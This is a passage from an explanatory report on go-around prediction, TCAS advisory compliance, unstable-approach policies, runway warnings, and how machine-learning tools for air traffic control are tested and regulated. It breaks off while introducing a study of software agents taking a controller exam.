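The tool is most useful farther from the runway, but it catches the fewest go-arounds there. It identifies only one in 13 at 6 nautical miles and about a fifth at 4. At 2 nautical miles it identifies a third, but by then it is too late for the controller to change the plan.

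These results also give a rough estimate of the disruption for each conflict prevented. In traffic like the exercise's, controllers who acted on every alert at 4 nautical miles would order about one unnecessary go-around for every seven conflicts they prevented. At 6 nautical miles, they would lose 11 departure gaps for every ten conflicts prevented, because they lose a gap even when the alert is correct. A lost gap probably does less harm than an unnecessary go-around, but the alerts at 4 nautical miles catch almost three times as many go-arounds. Beller and colleagues suggest using such a comparison to set a minimum precision, much as the cost rule would, but the project never estimated the costs.

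The controllers also worked a version with a heavy departing aircraft, whose wake could upset a lighter one behind it. Without a useful warning, the aircraft going around passed 221 metres above the heavy aircraft's path. With a true warning at 4 or 6 nautical miles, their paths never came close.

### A false prediction that comes true

In the table, the true and false cases at 4 nautical miles are identical because the controller orders a go-around in both. When the prediction is false, the order makes it come true, and a crew that would have landed must fly a second approach, which burns fuel, makes noise and takes up another place in the arrival queue.

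This would make the tool look more accurate than it is. If controllers responded in this way to all 155 alerts at 4 nautical miles in the first table, all 155 flights would go around and the measured precision would be 100 percent, although 20 of the predictions were wrong. It would also be 100 percent if the model had picked flights at random. The opposite error occurs when a controller's response prevents the predicted event, so an organisation needs to know what controllers did after each alert to correct its accuracy figures.

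Controllers could be misled as well. Abate and Humm conclude that controllers' trust would depend mainly on seeing how often the tool was right. At 4 nautical miles in busy traffic, they would never see that a flight had been wrongly flagged. If the developers then retrained the model on the new records, the wrongly flagged flights would count as go-arounds in the training data, and the model might flag more flights like them.

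Beller and colleagues acknowledge that, once a controller has acted, only a detailed investigation can show whether a prediction was right. Recording who initiated each go-around would help, because analysts could then exclude those ordered by controllers from the accuracy figures and the training data. But excluding them would remove most of the alerts from busy periods, which matter most. The organisation could also measure accuracy with the display switched off. The problem hardly arises at 6 nautical miles, where the controller clears the aircraft to land and can see what it does.

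### What the exercises left out

All five controllers agreed on the tactics, and the results give a single set of distances for each case. The distances are examples of what the tactics can do, because the aircraft always had the same weights and speeds and the go-around always began at the same point. A faster arrival or a slower departure would change the distances.

Controllers also knew before each run whether the aircraft would go around. In a real tower, they might be busy with another flight and learn of the go-around late. A go-around without a warning could then turn out worse than it did in the simulator, so the exercises may understate the value of a correct warning. But the exercises can't show whether a busy controller would notice a red label, or would still act on it after several false alerts.

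The 2022 report on the exercises concludes that controllers are willing to include the predictions in their decisions. But the later paper on the same exercises says the researchers assumed this willingness, because they wanted to find out which tactics were possible.

The exercises did not include go-arounds that the tool failed to predict. Beller and colleagues assumed that these would be the same as unpredicted go-arounds today, which is true only if controllers prepare as carefully when the tool gives no warning as they do now. Controllers might prepare less carefully after months of using the tool, and the researchers recognise that it would take long-term studies to find out.

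The exercises did not measure trust, attention or mental effort, so the number of actions is the only evidence about workload. A true warning at 4 nautical miles removed two actions and a false one added one, an average reduction of about 1.6 per alert. With only one alert in almost 1,500 approaches, this would make no difference to a normal shift. The more useful result is that the warning removed two of the three urgent actions after a go-around.

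### How often the tool would help

The conflict arises only when poor visibility, dense traffic and conflicting routes occur together. Beller, Abate and colleagues (2023), in *SafeOPS Final Project Results Report*, estimate that poor visibility occurs about 25 percent of the time, dense traffic 25 to 50 percent, and conflicting routes 10 to 25 percent. If these conditions were independent, all three would coincide between 0.6 and 3 percent of the time. In good visibility, controllers said they would separate the aircraft by eye and use a prediction only to stay aware of the situation.

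The final report counts about 30 relevant go-arounds in 300,000 approaches. This figure is at the top of the range, and the low estimates would give about 6. The true number could be higher, since go-arounds are probably more common in bad weather and heavy traffic.

The report estimates that the tool would improve safety in about 10 of the 30, but reduce capacity in about 4 cases. The figure of 10 looks too high, because a third is roughly the share of go-arounds that the model detects at 2 nautical miles, where the warning made no difference. Based on the share it detects at 4 nautical miles, the tool would help in about 6.

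Preventing a few conflicts in 300,000 approaches could still be worthwhile if the tool were inexpensive and had no side effects. But a side effect on even a small share of the other approaches could easily outweigh the benefit.

### Looking for side effects

Abate and Humm looked for such effects with an existing risk model from EUROCONTROL. It is a set of fault trees, diagrams that break an accident down into the failures that could lead to it. For example, a wrong clearance leads to danger on the runway only if the controller gives it and the crew or driver also fails to notice the mistake. If these failures are independent and have probabilities a and b, the chance of both is ab. Where either failure is enough on its own, the chance is

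1 − (1 − a)(1 − b).

Abate and Humm marked where a go-around prediction could change these probabilities for five kinds of accident, including collisions in the air and on the runway. In most of these places, the tool would give the controller more time, which should make mistakes less likely. They also added some possible new failures to the analysis.

A controller might let another aircraft cross the runway because the tool predicts that the arrival will go around, and then the arrival lands. A controller might also take the absence of an alert to mean that the aircraft will land, and not prepare for a go-around. After a late alert, a controller could be tempted to cancel a take-off when the aircraft is already rolling, which could send it off the end of the runway.

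The controllers considered all three very unlikely. They are trained never to base control on an assumption and always to have a second plan. They also said that stopping an aircraft during its take-off run is harder to manage than keeping two aircraft apart in the air, and it can overheat the brakes.

Two more controllers then rated the tool's effects on a seven-point scale. They expected a minor gain in awareness and a moderate gain in the time available to keep aircraft apart. One rated the likelihood of being misled by a prediction at 1 and the other at 2, where 1 meant "not at all". Neither had ever worked with the tool, and people's opinions of an aid can be a poor guide to how they will use it, as they were for Skitka's students.

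The written comments are more informative than the ratings. One of the two controllers expected to hold back some departures that would have gone without the tool. The same controller said they might also turn departing aircraft off their planned routes, or stop their climb, "a little more often", and warned that such instructions can cause misunderstandings. If many controllers responded like this, the tool would add work and some risk to flights that were never in danger. The exercises couldn't measure this because they used one departure and an agreed tactic.

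Abate and Humm did not calculate whether the overall risk would rise or fall. They left that to each airport's safety managers, who know the local traffic and weather, and to simulations with a more mature tool.

### What controllers wanted to know

Controllers found probabilities hard to use. They had little time to plan and did not want to work out what a 40 or 60 percent chance of a go-around meant for the next departure. They asked for a threshold high enough to make a go-around "almost certain", or for clear rules on what to do at lower probabilities. They accepted that the tool would miss some go-arounds as long as its predictions had 90 percent confidence, according to *Integrating predictive AI into air traffic management workflows*, an article from CORDIS, the EU's research information service.

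Controllers' preference for near-certain predictions is understandable, but it meant giving up the earlier and more numerous warnings that might have helped them most. A tool should wait for a probability of 80 percent only if a false alert does four times as much harm as a true one does good. A 50 percent chance of a go-around might be reason enough to keep a departure off the runway for another minute.

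The project's advice is also contradictory. Abate and Humm write that controllers can confidently treat an alert as almost certain, yet they identify mistaking a forecast for a fact as the tool's main danger. About one alert in eight is wrong at 4 nautical miles, and a controller who has learned that alerts are almost certain will be less ready for a false one.

The controllers also did not want to see information about possible accidents while they worked. They considered a go-around a normal manoeuvre and would rather spend any extra minutes watching the traffic than reading about risks. They wanted a short visual mark on the radar screen, with the reasons for a prediction available on request. They thought the risk model would be more useful in training and in discussions after a shift, although three of the five found its diagrams too complicated.

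Knowing the reason for a prediction could help controllers decide how far to trust the tool. Abate and Humm give the example of a day when several crews have reported strong winds on the approach. If the tool then predicts a go-around and gives "wind" as the reason, controllers will be more inclined to believe it. But the same wind affects every arrival, and most of them will land. A plausible reason can make a wrong prediction as convincing as a right one, so controllers would also need to know how often wind-based predictions had been correct.

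### After the exercises

Beller, Özer and colleagues (2024), in *Subset Simulation Based Operational Risk Assessment of Procedures for Go-Around Handling*, examined a new procedure under a much wider range of conditions. Because losses of separation can be rare, ordinary random simulation may need a huge number of runs to estimate how often they happen. Subset simulation needs far fewer because it works towards rare events in stages. For example, it can take the tenth of runs in which the aircraft came closest, generate more runs like those, and again keep the closest tenth. After four stages, it reaches events with a probability of 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000.

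The study confirmed that when the model predicts a go-around, the new procedure could avoid losses of separation by keeping the aircraft further apart than the current procedure does. This makes it less likely that the improvement seen in 2022 depended on one choice of speeds and weights. However, the study can't show whether controllers would notice a prediction, believe it, or stay prepared for a go-around when none was predicted.

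SafeOPS ended with a prototype that worked on recorded flights. Beller and colleagues write in the final report that the project did not investigate whether the model could run in real time, compare its costs with its benefits or assess its security. It is unclear whether anyone has since tested a live version with controllers or put one into service.

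## Do pilots act on the warnings they receive?

The controllers in the SafeOPS exercises could decide how to respond to a predicted go-around. Pilots who receive a resolution advisory have almost no choice, because the rules require them to follow it. Radar recordings nevertheless show that many respond too weakly, and some do not respond at all. Airlines also require pilots to go around after an unstable approach, but pilots obey that rule far less often.

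### What a resolution advisory demands

If the first resolution advisory in an encounter is to climb or descend, the required rate is 1,500 feet a minute. *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, 2017) reports that TCAS times its advisories on the assumption that the pilot will react within 5 seconds and then accelerate vertically at a quarter of gravity. The standard pilot model used in simulations allows only 2.5 seconds to react to a later change in the advisory, and assumes a stronger acceleration.

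Suppose an aircraft is in level flight and will meet another in 25 seconds. A pilot who responds as TCAS assumes is climbing at 1,500 feet a minute after about 8 seconds and has climbed about 460 feet by the time the aircraft meet. A pilot who reacts 5 seconds later climbs about 125 feet less. A pilot who reacts on time but climbs at only 400 feet a minute gains about 130 feet, which leaves little room for error because a near mid-air collision means passing within 100 feet vertically.

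TCAS coordinates the advisories it gives two equipped aircraft so that both manoeuvres add separation. A crew that ignores its advisory loses only the separation its own manoeuvre would have added, but a crew that manoeuvres in the opposite direction can also cancel out the separation the other crew gains.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing everyone on both aircraft. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigator, the BFU, describes the events second by second.

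Both aircraft were at 36,000 feet, on paths that crossed at right angles. The controller in Zurich was working alone because a colleague had gone to rest, which managers had tolerated for years. He was moving between two workstations and paying most attention to a delayed Airbus. He did not know that technicians working on the radar system had disabled the visual conflict alert. The direct telephone lines were also out of service. Controllers in Karlsruhe received a conflict alert on their own system about two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to call him.

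| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---:|---|
| 50 | Both crews receive a traffic advisory |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev crew to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Boeing crew to descend and the Tupolev crew to climb |
| 32 | A conflict alert sounds in Zurich, but nobody there notices it |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev crew |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing crew to descend faster |
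| 13 | The Boeing crew report their TCAS descent, but the controller does not hear them |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev crew to climb faster |

The Tupolev's pilot pushed the control column forward in the same second that TCAS issued an advisory to climb. The copilot, who had no official role on this flight, pointed out the advisory. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated the instruction to descend and said that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left. Once he saw the Tupolev descending, the controller returned his attention to the Airbus.

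The Boeing's crew followed their advisories, and the two aircraft collided at 34,890 feet. If the Tupolev had stayed level, it would have been about 1,100 feet above the Boeing then. The Tupolev's crew had decided to descend before they received their advisory, and did not take into account that the Boeing's crew had probably received the opposite one. Unlike people who show automation bias, they followed a person's instruction instead of the tool's correct one.

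The BFU named two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev crew continued to descend against their TCAS advisory. It also blamed incomplete and partly contradictory rules. The Tupolev operator's manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. The crew had completed TCAS training but could not practise in a simulator because theirs did not have TCAS.

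### The rule that followed

Since 1997, guidance on training pilots had said that a pilot who receives contradictory instructions from a controller and from TCAS "should follow the RA", meaning the resolution advisory (ICAO, 2022). Three months after the collision, the BFU asked ICAO to make this a requirement.

From November 27, 2003, ICAO required airlines' operations manuals to include policy, procedures and training requirements for collision-avoidance equipment (ICAO, 2003). The new procedure for pilots, set out in an appendix, is to respond to an advisory immediately unless that would endanger the aircraft, to follow it even against a controller's instruction, and never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Warnings about a stall, wind shear or the ground take precedence. The procedure also includes a caution that the aircraft a pilot can see may not be the one that caused the advisory,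 and that what pilots see can mislead them, especially at night. The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* sets out the same duties as a binding rule.

The clearer rule did not end the problem. On June 10, 2011, an Airbus A319 and a business jet came dangerously close in Swiss airspace, which the Swiss Accident Investigation Board investigated in its *Final Report no. 2165*. They passed 50 feet apart vertically and 0.6 nautical miles apart horizontally, according to Hradecky's *Final report of near-miss (Bern) June 2011* (2013), a summary reposted on a pilots' forum. One crew followed their advisory at first, then followed the controller instead. Researchers have used radar recordings to study how often this happens.

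### How often pilots comply

When a crew receives a resolution advisory, the aircraft's transponder sends a copy to radar stations on the ground. Researchers can match this message with the aircraft's recorded altitude to see what the crew did next.

Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, examined twelve months of recordings from the busy airspace of western and central Europe. They found 1,256 first advisories in more than nine million flight hours, about one every 7,000 hours, so a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would get one about every nine years. They analysed the 1,176 that lasted at least 8 seconds and could judge the response to 1,032 of them.

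Almost two thirds of the 1,176 warnings were instructions to level off, usually issued when an aircraft was quickly approaching its assigned altitude and another aircraft was at the next level.

Michalski and Drozdowski judged the responses in two ways. Method A compares the aircraft's vertical speed with the required speed at a fixed time after the advisory. After 8 seconds, 38 percent of responses were correct, 24 percent were too weak, 34 percent were in the opposite direction and about 5 percent were excessive. Among advisories that lasted at least 12 seconds, 55 percent of responses were correct at 12 seconds.

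Method A can count a correct response as a failure. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet a minute when TCAS tells the crew to level off. A pilot who reacts after 5 seconds and pushes with the firmness assumed in TCAS's design will still be climbing at about 1,550 feet a minute 8 seconds after the instruction. The Boeing crew at Überlingen would probably have failed Method A too, since they took about 14 seconds to reach 1,500 feet a minute. The BFU judged that they had reacted correctly, even though the captain was alone at the controls.

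Method B allows for reaction time and for how quickly the aircraft can change its vertical speed. Under this method, 55 percent of pilots followed the advisory correctly at 8 seconds and another 31 percent responded too weakly. About six in seven therefore moved in the right direction, and far fewer were classed as moving in the opposite direction than under Method A. The correct share was no higher at 12 seconds (54 percent), so slow reactions alone don't explain the remaining shortfall.

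Londner and Moss studied 80,955 American encounters from 2008 to 2016, nearly all close to large airports. They included only encounters that began with an instruction to climb or descend, and counted a pilot as complying if the aircraft reached 400 feet a minute in the right direction within 15 seconds. The overall compliance rate was 56 percent.

| | European study | American study |
|---|---|---|
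| Advisories | Climb, descend, level off and a few others | Climb and descend only |
| Vertical speed needed to count as a climb or descent | About 1,200 feet a minute, or less under Method B if the aircraft could not reach that in time | 400 feet a minute |
| When measured | 8, 12 or 16 seconds after the advisory | Any time within 15 seconds |
| Overall compliance | 38 to 58 percent, depending on method and time | 56 percent |
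| Compliance with climb and descend advisories | Never above 33 percent | 44 percent for climb, 77 percent for descend |

The overall rates look similar only because two differences between the studies offset each other. The European study included level-off advisories, which its pilots complied with best and the American study left out, but it also applied a much stricter standard to compliance with advisories to climb or descend. These figures therefore can't show whether European or American pilots comply more.

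The American definition also counts some pilots as complying even though they did nothing. An aircraft on a normal approach descends at about 700 feet a minute. If TCAS tells the crew to descend at 1,500 and they continue as before, that counts as compliance. Londner and Moss's model puts compliance above 99.9 percent for descend advisories to aircraft that are on closely spaced parallel approaches and already descending at about the normal rate. Londner and Moss suspect that their definition explains the link they found between vertical speed and compliance.

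Both studies cover only crews who received an advisory. In two weeks of European airline flights studied by Michalski and Drozdowski, about one flight in fifty lacked full TCAS protection for at least part of the time. Of all flights, 1.4 percent had no working TCAS, and another 0.6 percent flew for at least five minutes in a mode that gives traffic advisories but no resolution advisories. Michalski and Drozdowski think crews had mostly selected this mode by mistake.

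### Why pilots don't comply

Radar data show what an aircraft did but not why its crew did it. Michalski and Drozdowski did not study pilots' reasons, and the American recordings do not include controllers' instructions, so we cannot tell from either study how often pilots follow a controller instead of TCAS. The best clues to pilots' reasons come from the situations in which compliance is low.

| Situation in the American data | Share of pilots who complied |
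|---|---:|
| Not on a parallel approach | 62% |
| On an approach to parallel runways | 45% |
| Advisory reverses the aircraft's climb or descent | 29% |
| Advisory reverses it on a parallel approach | 7% |

Pilots appear to resist advisories that disrupt what they are doing. On approaches to parallel runways, 92 percent of the ignored advisories were instructions to climb, which would usually mean breaking off the landing. During these approaches, the crew can often see the other aircraft approaching its own runway, and TCAS often gives unnecessary advisories. Olszta and Olson note that some aviation organisations have asked for fewer advisories in such situations.

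American rules allow crews not to follow an advisory if they have definitely seen the aircraft that caused it and can stay safely clear. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has told manufacturers to make sure their flight manuals do not allow crews to disregard an advisory because they can see the other aircraft. The American exception depends heavily on the pilot identifying the right aircraft, which the helicopter crew at Washington may have failed to do.

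Compliance is also poor at high altitude, where aircraft close faster and are harder to see, so visual contact can't be the whole explanation. Of 28 European pilots told to climb when already above about 29,000 feet, only 4 had done so correctly after 8 seconds, and another 20 had responded too weakly. This suggests that many pilots accept the advisory but fly it too gently, perhaps because they rarely make abrupt manoeuvres with passengers on board.

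Poor training may be one reason pilots don't follow advisories. The *TCAS RA Survey* found that pilots had practised the less common advisories, such as climbing or descending through the other aircraft's altitude, only about 30 percent of the time. Around 5 percent of pilots involved in events where a crew did not follow an advisory reported no TCAS training in the previous five years. A pilot may go nine years without a real advisory, so simulator sessions are almost the only chance to practise. But without the same figures for pilots who did comply, the survey can't show that poor training made the difference.

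Michalski and Drozdowski found that airline pilots generally complied better than cargo, business and military pilots. They also examined 29 cases in which TCAS issued an instruction for a stronger or opposite manoeuvre because the first wasn't working. In 18 of them, the response after 8 seconds was too weak or in the wrong direction. The numbers are small, but a correct response matters most in these encounters.

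### Does low compliance make flying less safe?

Ignoring an advisory is often harmless, because most American advisories occur during normal operations. In the American data, aircraft whose crews did not respond often passed each other at exactly 500 or 1,000 feet, the distances pilots and controllers plan for. This suggests that the traffic was already safely separated.

Aircraft whose crews complied passed farther apart vertically in both studies. This is what TCAS is meant to achieve, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the manoeuvre because the encounters differed in other ways. Michalski and Drozdowski found too few cases of greatly reduced separation to draw statistically significant conclusions.

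Londner and Moss simulated almost four million dangerous encounters to estimate how pilots' compliance affects collision risk. They first made every pilot equally likely to respond, then made the probability depend on the type of advisory, the distance between the aircraft and their vertical speed. The estimated risk was higher in the second case because pilots were less likely to respond when responding would have helped most. Assuming an average compliance rate therefore made TCAS look safer than it was. ACAS X's engineers allowed for varied response times, but a new system could also account for which advisories pilots tend to resist. If two manoeuvres would both work, it may be better to advise the one the crew is more likely to follow.

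Neither radar study compares compliance before and after the 2003 rule, so neither can show that the rule changed pilots' behaviour. Showing this would require recordings from the same airspace in both periods, judged by the same method. IATA, the airlines' trade association, planned to add Method B to its shared flight-data system in 2025, which could let airlines track future changes in compliance. Flight recorders store vertical speed more precisely and more often than radar does, so their data should also help establish how many pilots actually move in the wrong direction.

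### Letting the autopilot fly the manoeuvre

If many pilots respond too gently, an autopilot that flies the advisory should raise compliance, because it can react in less than 5 seconds and hold the required vertical speed. Airbus says its function helps crews follow advisories, either by flying the manoeuvre through the autopilot or by showing the pilot how to fly it. A separate Airbus function is meant to prevent some advisories in busy airspace.

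Airbus makes this claim about its own product and supports it with the European compliance figures, which show a problem but not that the function solves it. Michalski and Drozdowski found no clear difference between Airbus and Boeing aircraft, but they did not separate Airbus aircraft that had the function from those that did not, so their result isn't evidence against it either. A fair test would compare aircraft of the same type at the same airline, with and without the function, and judge every advisory by Method B.

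Pilots could still overrule an automated response by disconnecting the autopilot, and a crew who believed the controller over the warning, as one did at Überlingen, might do so. Automation would probably help most with the 31 percent of responses that were in the right direction but too weak.

### Unstable approaches

Airlines require crews to go around if an approach is unstable. Typical policies set heights at which the approach must be within limits for speed, descent rate, path and configuration. Pilots usually have to notice for themselves that an approach is outside the limits, decide that the rule applies and give up a landing that still looks possible.

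Ding and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 3 percent of unstable approaches end in a go-around. It comes from the Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project of the Flight Safety Foundation, an independent non-profit organisation. The project published its final report in 2017. *A Tunnel Gaussian Process Model for Learning Interpretable Flight's Landing Parameters* (Goh, Lim and colleagues, 2020) gives what is probably the same estimate, as about 30 go-arounds from about 1,000 unstable approaches a day.

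The 3 percent figure depends on what counts as unstable. Goh and colleagues also cite a study of Boeing 737 flight data in which about 10 percent of flights were unstable. An airline with strict limits will record many slightly unstable approaches that pilots see no reason to abandon, so its compliance rate will look worse than that of an airline with looser limits.

The Flight Safety Foundation's explanation is partly psychological. Its project surveyed pilots about unstable approaches they had continued or abandoned. Those who continued tended to report less awareness of the aircraft's situation and a lower sense of risk. Many pilots also thought the limits were unrealistic, and airlines often did little when crews broke them. The survey relied on memory, and a pilot who landed safely may remember the approach as less risky than it seemed at the time. Goh and colleagues add that pilots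 continue unstable approaches to save fuel and time and to avoid disrupting other traffic.

Pilots also learn from the outcomes of unstable approaches. Nearly all of these approaches end in an uneventful landing, so the limits work like an alert with very low precision. Each unstable approach that a pilot continues seems to confirm that the limit was too strict, whereas a go-around always has a downside and carries some risk of its own.

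Full compliance would give controllers many more go-arounds to manage. JFK has about 195,000 arrivals and 770 go-arounds a year. If 4 percent of those arrivals were unstable and every crew followed the policy, unstable approaches alone would cause 7,800 go-arounds a year, about ten times the present total. Controllers would have to fit each of these aircraft back into the traffic, and some would conflict with departures, as in the SafeOPS exercises.

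Researchers have therefore asked whether the limits should change. Ding and colleagues cite several studies that used interviews and flight simulators to examine the current criteria and develop more detailed ones. Researchers at NASA and the FAA did some of the simulator studies, testing how deviations on the approach affect the landing. If an approach that is slightly fast at 1,000 feet usually ends in a good landing, but one that is still fast at 300 feet does not, the airline could require a go-around only in the second case, and pilots might take that rule more seriously.

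Simulator tests can show which deviations lead to long or hard landings. They are less useful for predicting how often crews will obey new limits, because a simulated go-around doesn't delay any passengers. To measure compliance, an airline could adopt the new limits in one fleet first and compare its go-around rates and landings with those of the other fleets. It would have to use the same definition of a stable approach throughout. Otherwise, the compliance rate could rise only because the new limits reclassify some approaches as stable.

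### Alerts about speed, height and stopping distance

Cockpit alerts could make these decisions easier by warning the crew when an approach is outside its limits. Honeywell's SmartLanding, for example, can warn that an aircraft is too fast, too high or landing too far along the runway. Airbus's Runway Overrun Prevention System estimates where the aircraft will stop and warns the crew if the runway is too short.

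Small landing errors can use up a lot of runway. An aircraft that touches down at 150 knots instead of 140 has about 15 percent more kinetic energy and needs about 15 percent more distance to stop with the same braking. Each second an aircraft floats above the runway at 140 knots uses another 72 metres. A pilot can feel the aircraft floating but may find it hard to judge how much runway is left, especially on a wet night.

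A crew warned before touchdown can still go around. After touchdown, they can usually only brake harder, and some systems increase the automatic braking for them. This can prevent an overrun without a pilot changing a decision, so a fall in overruns wouldn't necessarily mean that crews were abandoning more bad approaches.

Manufacturers can show that their software would have given a warning before a past accident, but not that the pilots would have acted on it. Airline data could show more if the airline recorded landings before and after switching on the alerts. A fall in long landings would suggest that pilots act on the alerts, although airlines that install them may also improve training and monitor their pilots more closely. Switching on the alerts in only half of a fleet would help to separate their effect from that of the other changes.

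Goh and colleagues propose a different kind of display, which would let controllers or pilots compare an aircraft's approach with earlier ones. They used a month of recordings from Singapore's Changi airport to model the usual range of positions and speeds at each point of an approach, and the display would show this range as a tunnel that narrows towards the runway. They tested how well the model reproduced flight paths, which doesn't show whether seeing the tunnel would change anyone's decisions.

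The tunnel could also falsely reassure crews. If crews usually continue unstable approaches, the recordings will contain many of them, and the model may treat a common but risky deviation as normal. Such a display would need limits based on what leads to a safe landing as well as on what most pilots do.

### Warnings about a runway in use

At Haneda, the tower's screens first showed the warning more than a minute before the collision, but it went only to controllers and so could not directly alert the airliner's crew to the aircraft on the runway. The NTSB recommended in 2000 that runway safety systems should also warn crews directly.

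Runway status lights warn pilots without a radio call. They are red lights set into the pavement, and a computer switches them on when surveillance data show that a runway is unsafe to enter or to take off from. Pilots must stop at a red light even if the controller has cleared them to go. They must not treat an unlit light as permission to go, because the system may have missed something or the controller may want them to wait for another reason.

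The FAA tested the lights at Dallas/Fort Worth airport from 2005. The Transportation Department's inspector general later compared the test runway's record over 29 months with its record over the previous 29 months. Runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on the runway without permission, fell from 10 to 3.

This is stronger evidence than a count of how many pilots stopped at red lights, because it includes a period without the lights. But the numbers are small. If the lights had no effect and an incursion was equally likely in either period, 3 or fewer of the 13 incursions would fall in the second period about 5 percent of the time. The first period may also have been unusually bad, in which case the number of incursions would probably have fallen anyway. Figures for the airport's other runways over the same months would help rule out a general improvement in safety.

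Pilots also have fewer reasons to resist the lights than other warnings. Stopping at a red light on a taxiway takes little effort and causes a short delay, whereas following a climb advisory on approach means giving up the landing. The decision is harder for a departing crew if the lights come on during the takeoff roll, because stopping at high speed is also risky.

Cockpit alerts could cover runways that have no lights and warn crews on final approach. Honeywell's SURF-A system uses the positions that other aircraft broadcast to warn pilots of traffic on the runway. It would not detect an aircraft or vehicle that doesn't broadcast its position. Demonstration flights can show that the system detects a conflict and sounds the alert in time, but they are a poor guide to what airline crews would do, because the pilots on a demonstration know that a conflict is coming.

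Designers also have to choose whether an alert describes the traffic or tells the crew to go around. A description lets the crew judge whether to continue, which is useful if the aircraft ahead is about to leave the runway. But pilots continue most unstable approaches, so they might also wait too long to go around here. A command would save time, but if it often turned out to be unnecessary, crews could start to disregard it, as they often do with climb advisories on parallel approaches.

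## What must be shown before a tool enters service?

A demonstration flight can show that a cockpit alert detects traffic on the runway. Before its crews depend on that alert, an airline also needs to know how often the alert will be wrong on ordinary flights, what crews do when it is wrong, and whether anyone would notice if it got worse. No single test answers all of these questions, so developers ideally test in several stages, each closer to live operations than the one before.

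### From model to operation

| Stage | What people do | What they can learn | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept of use | Write down who gets the prediction and what they may do with it | Whether a useful response exists | Whether software can predict the event |
| Offline test | Run the model on recorded flights that it was not trained on | Precision, recall and calibration on past traffic | Effects of faulty live data |
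| Shadow running | Run the model on live traffic with the display off | Precision and recall in real conditions | How operators respond |
| Human-in-the-loop simulation | Have controllers or pilots work with and without the tool | Responses, workload and missed events | Habits that form over months |
| Limited use | Give the tool to a few trained people at one site, with a fallback | Behaviour in real work | Rare failures |
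| Monitoring | Keep comparing predictions with outcomes | Slow decline and some rare failures | What would have happened without the alert |

The team should write the concept of use first, because every later step is judged against it. With a go-around predictor, for example, the tower controller might see an alert when the arrival is 4 nautical miles out and be allowed to hold a departure, but never to release one early because there is no alert. The concept of use should also list the conditions in which the display stays off. The team can then estimate the consequences of right and wrong alerts and choose a threshold. At this point the team should also decide which results would stop the project, since people who have spent years on a model will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

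Shadow running gives the cleanest measurement of accuracy, but it can take months. To measure a recall of about 90 percent to within 5 percentage points, a team needs roughly 140 go-arounds. JFK has that many in a little over two months, and Munich in about five. Measuring recall to within the same margin for a single cause that accounts for a tenth of go-arounds would take almost two years at JFK.

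Researchers have to include far more events in a simulation than a controller would normally see, so participants expect them. The results are useful for comparing two displays or seeing what people miss when the tool fails without warning, but they are a poor guide to how a controller would respond to the first alert in three weeks. Limited operational use provides some of that evidence, especially if managers choose at random which days the display is on, so that differences in weather and traffic tend to even out.

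### What European regulators ask for

EASA's most detailed guidance on machine-learning software is a 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*. It classifies systems by how much they assist people or make decisions themselves.

| Level | Role of the software | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers or analyses information | A learned go-around probability |
| 1B | Helps a person choose an action | A suggested heading |
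| 2A | Decides and acts under a person's direction | Software that sends routine instructions the controller has delegated |
| 2B | Works with a person towards a shared goal, under supervision | An agent that shares a sector with a controller |
| 3A | Decides and acts, with a person as a safeguard | An agent that runs a sector and calls for help |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | An agent that runs a sector alone |

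The wording of an alert can therefore change the level. "Go-around likely" is information, but "hold the departure" is advice and would move the same model from 1A to 1B.

More human-factors objectives apply at higher levels. For a level 1A tool, existing guidance on displays covers most of what is needed. When software gives advice, its developer should work out which outputs need an explanation, how much detail suits the user and whether there is time to read it. The software should also indicate how reliable an output is and warn the user when it is outside the conditions it was designed for. Training should cover what to do in that situation. These objectives are fairly consistent with the findings of the experiments on trust, but a developer could meet them with a confidence display that nobody has time to use, a problem that only a test with users would reveal.

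The paper also calls for evidence about how developers built the model, including whether the training data cover the intended conditions. Testing alone can't establish very low failure rates. Running for n hours without a failure puts the rate below about 3/n per hour, so showing a rate of one failure per billion flight hours would take about three billion hours without a failure.

None of this is binding. In November 2025, EASA proposed turning the approach into formal specifications for machine learning at levels 1 and 2 (Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07). It scheduled a second proposal for 2026 to connect the general framework to the rules for each part of aviation. A proposal creates no duties, and even after adoption, an "acceptable means of compliance" is only one recognised way to meet a binding rule. A company may show that another way works as well.

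The binding rules are older and don't depend on whether a tool uses machine learning. Under Regulation (EU) 2017/373, an air traffic service provider must assess the safety of a change to its systems, including people and procedures, and notify its national authority. If the authority decides to review the change, the provider can't introduce it without approval. The EU's AI Act mostly leaves aviation safety equipment to aviation law, but the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when writing new aviation rules.

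### The American approach

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* is also a policy statement, not a regulation. It favours working within existing aviation rules and starting with lower-risk uses. It distinguishes systems that finish learning before approval from systems that keep learning in service, because the latter may no longer behave as they did in the approval tests.

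*Governing AI with Existing Authorities*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, sets out a process for finding which legal powers already apply to AI in aircraft and air traffic control, and where new law may be needed.

The FAA already oversees both cockpit equipment and air traffic control tools, but in different ways. A manufacturer must show the FAA that its cockpit equipment meets certification rules, which require more harmful failures to be less likely. For air traffic control, the FAA is the buyer and operator as well as the regulator. Its air traffic organisation assesses the risk of a new tool, and a separate FAA office oversees that work. This process can be rigorous, but outsiders learn how a tool performed only if the FAA publishes the results.

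### An air traffic exam for software

British researchers have tried assessing software by a standard that regulators already accept for people. In the 2026 study by Carvell and colleagues, two software agents took a version of the assessment that NATS gives trainees at the end of its five-month basic en route course. UK law sets the requirements for that course through the Civil Aviation Authority.

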